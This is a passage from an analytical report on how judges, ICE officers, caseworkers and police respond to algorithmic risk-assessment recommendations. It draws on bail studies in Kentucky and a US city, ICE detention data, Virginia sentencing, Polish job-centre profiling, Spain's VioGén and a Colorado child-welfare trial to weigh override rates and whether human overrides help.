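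This is the more convincing evidence that the recommendation itself mattered. But the comparison group is still the high-risk defendants, who are very different from first-time petty suspects. If anything else in the law made judges more lenient with petty suspects in particular, it would look like an effect of the recommendation.

Judges also continued to reject the recommendation often. If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, they still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants covered by the recommendation.

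The advice may have had unusual weight in Kentucky, where judges decide without seeing the defendant and no prosecutor reviews the charges first.

### Whether the Kentucky effect lasted

Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found less dramatic results. It also showed a clear change in how judges set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes rose as well. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

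The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because lenient bail and release are different outcomes. If a judge waives a $500 bail that the defendant would have paid within the hour, the bail decision changes but the defendant goes home either way. Kentucky judges can also revise bail for anyone who hasn't paid after 24 hours, so some defendants who first got money bail would soon have gone home without paying it. A recommendation can therefore change many first decisions without leading to the release of many more defendants.

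Albright's main figure is an average over the two years after the law, so it doesn't show whether the effect faded. An effect that fell from 20 points to 10 could produce much the same average as a steady 15. Her analysis stops in June 2013 because Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment the following month, and later data would also reflect judges' response to the new tool. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes from the early years, and a court that adopted similar recommendations couldn't count on the effect lasting.

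### Immigration detention loses a recommendation

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change. ICE arrests people the government wants to deport and decides whether to hold them while their cases are pending. Since 2013, its officers nationwide have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. The program could originally make four recommendations: detain, detain but allow release on bond, release, or let a supervisor decide (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*). An officer who disagrees with the recommendation has to give reasons, and a supervisor then makes the final decision.

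On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the list of possible recommendations. ICE said it wanted to bring the program into line with the president's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). Officers kept their formal power to release people. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports an ICE spokesman's statement that deportation officers always make the final custody decisions.

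Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. ICE released about 10% of people before it and about 5% after, including releases on bond. The sudden drop suggests that the change to the program caused it, because if officers had been growing stricter since the start of the year, the rate would have fallen gradually. But an order that reached officers the same week could also have caused the drop.

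Officers overrode "detain" recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the program now made them in more than nine cases out of ten. If the program had no influence, officers would have kept releasing about 10% of people, which would have required far more overrides. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the program's advice, which further limited the effect of the overrides.

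When ICE changed the program's rules for recommending, it also changed how the program scored flight risk and made it refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. An officer who saw a higher flight risk together with "detain" might have been responding to either. Hausman can't separate the two effects, so the drop in releases reflects the combined effect of all the changes. Kentucky is better evidence about recommendations alone, because the scoring method there stayed the same.

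### How ICE officers treated "release" and "detain"

Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting where officials so rarely reject advice to detain, and suggests this may be because the officers lacked independence. Unlike judges, they needed a supervisor's approval to release someone. Fear of blame, as in Albright's model, could also explain the imbalance, and so could a simple preference for detention. The requirement to give reasons can't explain it, because it applied to both kinds of override.

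Releases fell by half after ICE eliminated "release" recommendations, even though officers had rejected most of them. Some of the earlier releases therefore seem to have depended on the recommendation.

"Release" had never been a common recommendation. Defense One (2018) reports that the program recommended it in only 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013, about 1,500 out of more than 200,000, and that officials often overrode those recommendations.

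The officers also influenced the program. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the program. The Obama administration had meant it to steer officers away from needless detention. Officers objected more often to low risk ratings than to high ones, and the administration kept adding, deleting and reweighting items to reduce the objections. Disagreement fell over time, perhaps partly because the program had moved closer to what officers already wanted. If so, a rising adherence rate would be a sign of the officers' influence on the program.

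Officers' disagreement with the program also rose and fell while the program stayed the same. In the year after the 2012 election, their objections to one version dropped from 30% of cases to just over 15%, perhaps because they got used to it. As the 2016 election approached, objections rose from about 4% to almost 14%. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump during that campaign, and Koulish and Calvo found that officers became more punitive in the days that followed. The cases may also have changed during these periods, but officers' politics seem to have affected how they treated the same kind of advice.

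### What the New York records add

*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analyses 20,433 decisions that ICE's New York office made before and after the change. It is a sworn statement for a lawsuit in which the New York Civil Liberties Union represented the plaintiffs. The table covers the people whom the program rated low for both danger and flight risk. The figures for the two parts of 2017 were calculated from Hausman's totals.

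| Decision date | Low-risk cases | Program recommended release | ICE released outright | ICE allowed bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 41% | 15% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 54% | 11% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 23% | 1% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% | 0% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 95% | 20% | 1% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0% | 3% | 1% |

Hausman says in the declaration that the change in the program's recommendations triggered the change in decisions. The table only partly supports this, because officials were already turning against release while the program still recommended it. In the first five months of 2017, the program recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people and ICE released 31, so officials rejected at least 117 of those recommendations, or 79%. Koulish and Evans say this began in February 2017 and argue that the officers' dissent led to the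 program's change in June. Removing the recommendation may still have mattered, because outright releases then fell from 20% to 3%.

Something similar happened in 2015, after ICE removed the recommendation to allow bond in February. Across the New York office, the share of people detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. But people with low ratings on both scales also became much less likely to get bond or to go free, even though the program had never recommended bond for them. ICE had adopted new enforcement priorities a few months earlier, and the number of people passing through the office fell by half, so both the policy and the people had changed. Officers may also have taken the removal of one lenient option as a sign that they should use the others less.

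In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, the program made no recommendation in 206 of 233 cases involving low-risk people in New York, leaving the decision to a supervisor. This contradicts news reports that the program always recommended detention from June 2017 on. ICE released or allowed bond for only 8 of the 233 people, so supervisors must have chosen detention in at least 198 of the 206 cases. Automation bias can't explain these decisions, because the supervisors had no recommendation to follow. They were probably carrying out what they understood to be the agency's policy, whether or not the program recommended detention.

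Before 2015, officers in New York also sometimes overrode recommendations to detain. In 2013, the program recommended detention for 95 low-risk people there, and at least 29 of them got bond or release.

The spokesman quoted by Vice also said the program could still make recommendations about bond. Hausman found no such recommendations in the 11,185 New York cases after 13 February 2015.

### Sentencing in Virginia

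Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. It recommends for or against "diversion", a punishment such as probation in place of prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that showing judges the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter sentences for those with low scores.

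Virginia's judges also overrode many recommendations, rejecting 57% of those for diversion and 27% of those against it, according to figures Hausman cites for comparison with ICE. Like the judges, ICE officers rejected lenient recommendations more than half the time, but they hardly ever rejected harsh ones.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from the recommendation. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool suggested. Black defendants received longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias against outsiders. But judges see things in a case that researchers don't, so the difference can't show how much of it comes from prejudice.

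Youth raises the risk score, but it is also a traditional reason for mercy, so a judge could accept that the prediction was accurate and still reject the advice.

Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation to divert. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison or jail, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people who were locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the simulation still has the selective labels problem.

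The influence of the scores shrank over the years, as Stevenson also found for bail in Kentucky. It should have grown if judges had gradually learned to rely on the tool. Judges may have followed the scores at first out of curiosity or duty, then gone back to sentencing as they had before. The average decline could also hide differences between judges, with some no longer using the scores and others still following them.

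### Advice that was wrong by accident

A mistake in a recommendation can also serve as a natural experiment. If a clerk adds up the points incorrectly, the recommendation changes but the defendant and the crime don't. Researchers can then compare similar cases with correct and incorrect recommendations, and any difference in the decisions should come from the recommendations.

In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied Maryland's advisory guidelines, which use the facts of a case to recommend a range of sentences. About a tenth of the guideline worksheets contained errors, and recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. For drug offences, the effect was about half as large as the overall match between sentences and guidelines would suggest. The rest of the match was agreement that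 would have occurred anyway. The study found no such effect for property offences, perhaps because judges handle so many that they have a firm idea of the usual sentence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the study, in which worksheet errors affected defendants' sentences, as evidence of anchoring. It could equally be a case of reasonable trust in a document that is usually right, because a judge with no reason to recheck the arithmetic would also have given a longer sentence when the number was too high.

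In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores staff saw were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the advice when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

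The result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that staff spotted the errors. If they had ignored the scores and relied only on what callers told them, their decisions would still have matched correct scores more often than wrong ones, because correct scores reflect the facts of the case. The finding does show that staff were not simply following the scores. Wrong scores may still have changed some decisions, since staff can reject bad advice more often than good advice and still accept a fair amount of it.

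Hotline staff may have resisted the errors better than Maryland's judges did because they had other information to check the scores against. A worker who has just heard that a child is in hospital has a good reason to doubt a low score. A judge can't tell from the facts of a burglary or a drug sale whether the worksheet should recommend 18 months or 24.

### Are the effects "at most modest"?

Many other studies simply compare a court or agency before and after it adopted a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies. After adoption, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower than before, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower.

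Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the size of the effect depends on the starting rate. If a court had been locking up 50% of defendants, the odds were 1, and a fall to 0.63 means locking up about 39%. If it had been locking up 20%, the same proportional fall in the odds brings the rate down to about 14%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a court would notice a drop from 50% to 39%.

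The quality of the studies is the better reason for caution. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall evidence as weak. A county that buys a risk tool may also be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways, which could explain part of the fall.

In 2024, Spencer Lawson, Emma Narkewicz and Gina Vincent reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity. They found little evidence that risk tools had widened or narrowed disparities but, like Viljoen and colleagues, judged most of the studies to be weak. The tools could therefore still have a sizable effect on disparities, as the racial gap in Virginia's departures suggests.

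Dyevre and Shahvaroughi base their "at most modest" conclusion largely on these reviews, the Virginia study and the Wisconsin trial. They acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive. Their references include neither Albright nor Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which falls within their subject. They also leave out Hausman, but they set out to cover only criminal justice.

In Kentucky, the rise of 30% to 40% amounts to 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points in Albright's estimate for defendants near the cut-off. The effect on agreement in Wisconsin was about the same size in percentage points, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat it as part of a null result because the judge's error rate didn't change. The drop at ICE was also about 5 points, but it halved releases. The same effect can therefore look modest in percentage points and large as a relative change.

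Some of the disagreement remains after this adjustment. Among Kentucky's most obviously low-risk defendants, the rise was large, at 15 points, and the law's own effect is easiest to isolate for that group. The conclusion that effects are modest also relies partly on later outcomes, such as incarceration and reoffending. These can stay almost the same when decisions change, as Stevenson's results for release in Kentucky show.

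Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the fading in Virginia should ease the fear that judges will come to over-rely on automated advice. It is fair evidence about judges who can ignore a score without consequences, but much weaker evidence about officers whose supervisors overrule them for releasing people. New York's ICE office was still detaining 98% of people without bond in 2019, more than two years after the program stopped recommending release.

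The size of the effect also depends on how much the advice differs from what officials already do. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail far more often than judges were granting it, so it could change many decisions. In Wisconsin, the judge made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so following every recommendation could have changed only the other 30%. Before adopting a tool, a court can work out this limit by running last year's cases through it and counting how often the recommendation differs from the judge's decision.

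## How often officials overrule the system, and whether it helps

Many agencies that use a recommendation system have never run a trial or changed its rules, so the override rate is often the only evidence of its influence. The rate was 5% or less in Poland's job centres and Spain's police stations, and 18% among judges in one American city.

### Override rates from systems in use

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups called profiles. People in profile II could apply for most kinds of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile I could mainly get job placement, and those in profile III had no right to join the regular programmes. A caseworker interviewed each person and chose answers from a fixed list, then the software calculated a score and proposed a profile. Caseworkers could accept the proposal without explanation,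 but to choose a different profile they had to type a justification, which the software recorded, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018).

Early statistics showed that officials overrode the system in just under 1% of cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), by two sociologists, later put the figure below 4%.

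Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who report abuse by a partner or former partner. The risk level determines their protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure, as does ABC News. Both may be repeating the 2014 result, so they don't show that officers still keep the automatic result as often. The Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

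The override rate for RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to assess prisoners, is unconfirmed.

The American figures come from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the second score. Before the judge decides, a pretrial officer can recommend departing from the algorithm.

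| System | Date of data | Override rate | What an override involved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, job centres | early years of the system | just under 1% | typed justification, recorded by the software | AlgorithmWatch |
| Poland, job centres | study published in 2022 | below 4% | the same | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| Spain, police | 2014 | about 5% | officer raises the risk level by hand | AlgorithmWatch |
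| US city, pretrial officers | 2016–2020 | about 8% | specific situations only, with a supervisor's approval | Angelova and colleagues |
| US city, judges | 2016–2020 | 18% | allowed for any reason | Angelova and colleagues |

Officials override the system less often where overriding takes more effort, but the systems differ in so many other ways that the table can't show that effort is the cause. ICE officers, for example, had to give reasons for every override and still rejected most recommendations to release.

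The judges' rate also depends on what counts as an override. Angelova and colleagues report that judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and only 12% of recommendations to release, the reverse of the pattern among ICE officers and Virginia's judges. But the paper counts anyone who got out before trial as released, including people who paid money bail, which the algorithm never recommends. Judges had set money bail for 37% of those who got out. Even if that included every high-risk defendant who got out, at least 26% of the people recommended for release must have paid for it. Together with the 12% who stayed in jail, this means judges departed from the recommended terms in at least 38% of the cases where the algorithm recommended release.

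The 54% figure is uncertain for a similar reason. A judge who sets high bail for a high-risk defendant may expect him to stay in jail, but if the defendant pays, the decision is recorded as a lenient override. These figures are therefore poor evidence against the theory that judges find it safer to reject a recommendation to release than a recommendation to detain.

### What a rate near zero can mean

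Agreement alone probably doesn't explain the Polish caseworkers' low override rate, because two officials rarely agree with each other as often as the caseworkers agreed with their software. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, different magistrates made the same decision only about 55% of the time, and a single magistrate did so only 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because the cases weren't identical and bail hearings differ from job-centre interviews. Still, if caseworkers had judged each person independently, we would expect them to disagree with the software in far more than 4% of cases.

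In Poland, the records overstate how often caseworkers agreed with the software, because caseworkers could influence its result. They entered the answers to 16 of the program's 24 questions, so a caseworker who wanted someone in profile II could choose answers that might lead there. If the software then proposed profile II, the records would show agreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. An article by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes some clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker and others who adjusted the profile. Both groups would have had override rates close to zero.

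The Spanish figure could also understate disagreement. Published accounts describe officers raising the risk level but not lowering it. If officers can't lower it, those who think a score is too high have no way to record that.

Other explanations involve pressure on staff. According to AlgorithmWatch, caseworkers in Poland mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The typed justification would have made both problems worse, because it took time and left a record. In Spain, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked, according to a text by Eticas in the AI Incident Database. Eticas adds that its sample doesn't represent all victims and lawyers.

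Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén, gave ABC News a more favourable explanation. He said that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its result, and that it reduces bias from professionals' subjective judgement. Their trust would be reasonable if they had seen the tool do well, but it could also have grown because they rarely found out when it was wrong.

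An agency could test each explanation with records or small experiments of its own:

- To measure agreement, it could have officials decide a sample of cases before they see the system's proposal. If they match it 97% of the time without seeing it, a low override rate needs no other explanation.
- If workload is the cause, overrides should fall on busy days. Time stamps would also show whether officials accept proposals within seconds.
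- To test for fear, it could hide officials' names from supervisors for some months and see whether overrides rise.
- To test the effect of the form, it could require a reason for acceptance too, as suggested earlier for Kentucky.
- To find workarounds, it could look for answers that staff changed after seeing a proposed profile, or for an unusual number of scores just past the line between two profiles.

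These causes can overlap, since a tired caseworker may skip a form she would have filled in on a quiet day. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It groups the influences on caseworkers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

Whether a low override rate is bad depends on the quality of the tool. In Poland, before parliament had passed the law on profiling, the ministry first set the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data were unreliable and that the formula followed prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. HIIG reports that the actual shares were 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile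 III, the group with the fewest options. Nobody had shown that the formula measured people's needs, so a caseworker who never overrode the software was probably making mistakes.

### How to tell whether overrides help

If a judge releases someone against advice and he commits a crime, that doesn't prove that overrides are harmful, because some people whom the algorithm would have released commit crimes too. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge's overall results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants:

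*difference = (misconduct rate among those the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share)*

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of those released commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 10 of those would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 12.5%, so the judge did 2.5 percentage points worse.

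Keeping the share of defendants released the same separates a judge's skill from her strictness. She may override the algorithm only because she wants fewer people released than its designers did. If she still agrees with it about which defendants are riskier, she releases the same 80 people and the difference is zero.

The selective labels problem also applies here, because the judge will have jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. The researchers address it by using the court's rota. The court sits day and night, and about 60 judges take turns. Defendants get whichever judge is on duty, which is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. After adjusting for shift and time, each judge therefore sees much the same mix of defendants.

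Among defendants the algorithm recommends releasing, lenient judges release almost all and strict judges release fewer. For each judge, the researchers plot the defendants' misconduct rate against the share released, then fit a straight line through the points and extend it to 100%. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% (standard error 0.8) if all these defendants were released, as they would be if the algorithm decided. Repeating this with stricter and more lenient cut-offs gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rates across the full range of judges' release rates, from just over 70% to over 95%.

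### Nine judges in ten did worse

On average, judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate (standard error 0.5). Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1).

They also compare the judges with random release, under which the expected misconduct rate would be that of all defendants. They estimate that rate at 14.7% (standard error 1.0). Among the people judges actually released, it was 15.9%. By this measure, 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

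The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with a coin toss. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%, and may be less than half. The estimate for all defendants also requires a guess about high-risk people whom even lenient judges often detain. The comparison with the algorithm depends more on lower-risk defendants, and some judges release nearly all of those. When the researchers did not extend the line past the most lenient judge and made worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

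Oddly, the published figures also imply that the high-risk defendants whom judges jailed would have misbehaved less often, if released, than the low-risk defendants whom judges did release. About 29% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released went on to misbehave, but the extrapolated estimates imply that only about 20% would have done so if judges had released all of them. That would put the rate for those who stayed in jail at about 8%. Judges may have chosen that badly, but the sampling error is large, and the straight-line extrapolation may underestimate the risk of people whom most judges detain.

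The city's judges also had little chance to learn anything about a defendant that was unavailable to the algorithm's designers. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the public defender added little. The report included some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges who question defendants and hear arguments from both sides might make better use of their power to override, though they would also have more chances to react to a defendant's appearance.

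This result does not necessarily conflict with the Wisconsin trial, where the formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, because the two studies tested different things. The Wisconsin analysis tested the formula's actual recommendations, whose faults included needless cash bail. Angelova and colleagues move the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge, so a cut-off that was too harsh would not count against it. Their main test therefore measures how well the algorithm ranks defendants and does not directly test its recommendations.

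The recommendations look good in this city as well. If judges had followed every one, 84.5% of defendants would have been released instead of 83%, and the expected misconduct rate among those released would have been 13.8% instead of 15.9%.

### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10 per cent of the 62 judges, or about six, beat the algorithm. The standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the true number could be anywhere from none to about fourteen. The results for individual judges are mostly too noisy to show which ones did.

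To study how better judges work, Angelova and colleagues therefore used a wider group, called "high-skill". It includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did worse. On average, the group beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points, while the other judges did worse than the algorithm by 3.5 points. These averages imply that the high-skill group handled a little over a fifth of the cases.

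The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The differences were in how they used facts that the algorithm left out:

- Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct.
- They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose report listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community. Both facts did predict misconduct.
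- They set money bail more often, by 9.9 percentage points among defendants with the same risk score. High-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.
- In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the low-skill group gave more weight to demographic factors, particularly race, and the high-skill group to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

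The most striking difference between low-skill and high-skill judges appeared after they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the arrest provided almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges showed no detectable change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants.

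Better prediction may not explain the whole difference between the groups. If drug treatment or supervision helps people stay out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at guessing who is dangerous. Under this method, that lower rate would look like skill in choosing whom to release. A court that wanted to copy these judges would need to know how much of the difference came from treatment or supervision, because it could order more treatment while still following every recommendation to release.

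It would be hard to pick these judges from their backgrounds. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict skill. Only police experience did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. That result is fairly weak, because the researchers tested many characteristics and one could look important by chance. Past performance was more useful. Among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of a judge's cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after adjusting for noise.

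### The case for limiting overrides

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues made the earlier argument for trusting algorithms over judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied bail in New York City and found that machine learning could predict missed court dates better than judges did. As Manchanda and colleagues summarise the results, using such predictions could also reduce the jail population and racial disparities. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges who have an algorithm improve on it by correcting its mistakes, and found that most did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

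They also applied the more complex type of algorithm used by Kleinberg and colleagues to their own city. It lowered the expected misconduct rate by a further 0.4 percentage points and outperformed 95% of judges. The city's simple points system also outperformed most judges, so a court would not need advanced technology to benefit from limiting overrides.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that, with the same number of releases, letting the algorithm decide would prevent about 300 missed court dates and new offences a year, saving about $2.8 million. Alternatively, the city could release about 1,950 more people a year without raising the misconduct rate, which would be worth about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The $58 million figure doesn't support the algorithm in particular, because it comes from releasing everyone, which a court could do without an algorithm. It also depends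 on the uncertain estimate for all defendants. Still, it suggests that bad overrides mainly harm people who didn't need to be in jail.

Discretion also makes a defendant's freedom depend on which magistrate is on duty. In Harris County, two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so a 22-year-old could get a personal bond from one and a demand for cash from the other. The defendant has no way to know this or argue about it, since neither magistrate has to explain why the other would have decided differently. A published points system would at least treat the defendant the same whoever was on duty.

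Greater fairness doesn't explain most judges' mistakes in prediction, since only about a third of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm. The judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer. The researchers couldn't explain the result by supposing that judges cared more about serious crime than missed hearings, because about 91% still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

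Studies of other professions have found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which doctors usually had no measurable justification for departing from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat. As a counterexample, they note that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

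Together these findings shift the burden of proof onto officials who defend the power to override. A court has to choose a rule before it knows which overrides will be good ones. Officials usually defend the power by describing a case in which the system was obviously wrong, and such cases do exist. But if most judges use the power badly, and nobody can identify the exceptions from their qualifications, giving every judge full discretion will produce many bad decisions for the sake of a few good ones.

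### What one measure of accuracy leaves out

Judges often have to do more than predict misconduct. At sentencing they may also consider punishment, mercy and what the victim suffered, so overruling the system can be right even if it makes reoffending slightly more likely. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to sentencing. The objection is weaker for the city they studied, where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. If judges there released someone because he had children to look after, they were pursuing an aim that, even if humane, the legislature had ruled out.

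Even so, the method holds constant only the number of people in jail. It treats detaining a single parent the same as detaining someone without dependants, if neither would have misbehaved. A legislature might reasonably want judges to consider that difference, but it should do so by changing the law, because judges who consider it now must do so quietly.

Fairness to the individual is a stronger reason to let officials keep some power to override. A points system treats people with the same recorded facts alike, even when the record is wrong. Manchanda and colleagues looked for decisions by Harris County magistrates that didn't fit any of the simple rules consistent with the same magistrate's other cases. These made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then read the documents for a sample of cases. Every unexplained decision in the sample involved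 an error in the data or a form, charges from outside the county that were missing from the data, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned.

This shows that decisions that look arbitrary in a database can have reasons behind them. It doesn't show that the reasons were good, because the study did not test whether those defendants went on to behave better. The magistrates were also departing from their own habits rather than from a system's advice. But the examples of wrong records make a complete ban on overrides difficult to defend, because a man scored on somebody else's conviction has a valid complaint even if the tool is accurate on average.

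A court could address that complaint by letting judges correct the facts but not the score. If the record contained another man's conviction, the judge would remove it and the system would recalculate the score. She could not release or detain someone because of a general feeling about him. This would prevent many of the low-skill judges' mistakes, such as those they make after a shocking case. It would also stop the better judges from using what they know about a defendant's mental health or addiction, unless the designers added those facts to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

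Courts could also give judges with good records more freedom to override the system. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single policy on overrides suits everyone, because its effect depends on who is deciding. But a court would need years of data to rate individual judges, and it would still rate some of them wrongly. Defendants might also object that the law gave only some judges the power to help them.

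A more familiar way to limit overrides is to require a supervisor's approval, as the city already did for its pretrial officers. Nearly all the overrides these officers recommended were for detention. The officers may have noticed more dangers than reassuring facts, or supervisors may have been more willing to approve detention than release. If supervisors did favor detention, the same requirement for judges would block lenient overrides more often than harsh ones, and more people would wait for trial in jail.

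## What officials say and do when watched at work

An override rate doesn't show whether an official who accepted a recommendation had read it. To find out, some researchers have recorded officials' meetings, sat in courtrooms or asked officials how they use their tools. These studies are small, but they have found habits that don't appear in the records, such as officials changing the answers on a form until they get the score they want.

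### A child-protection team looks at the score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate and which to close. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a program that scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home within two years, and had randomly chosen which teams could see the score.

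The program made a prediction but did not recommend a decision. It used 460 facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child-protection and benefits agencies, and nothing from the new report. A team went through the family's history and the report, discussed what to do, and only then looked up the score, so caseworkers already had their own answer to defend when they saw it. Each report took about 12 minutes on average.

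When the score matched their own judgment, caseworkers said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called such scores "useless", and another described a 12 as a "very neutral number".

These scores were more informative than the caseworkers thought. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. One team shrugged at an 8 after a long discussion of a difficult case, apparently taking it to mean that the case could go either way. The screen also showed the percentage for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the number out of 20. But a child who is unlikely to enter foster care may still need a caseworker's visit, so a low chance of removal isn't enough reason to close a report.

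When the score surprised them, caseworkers usually looked for reasons the program was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to things like a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about drug use were old and the agency had already investigated them. One caseworker admitted to being surprised by a score but said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

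Some of the objections were sound. The program left out the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score. Others were guesses. Despite three hours of training, some caseworkers didn't know what records the program used, and several wrongly assumed that it counted parents' criminal histories. The complaints about history and context apply equally to scores that agreed with the team, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question those scores.

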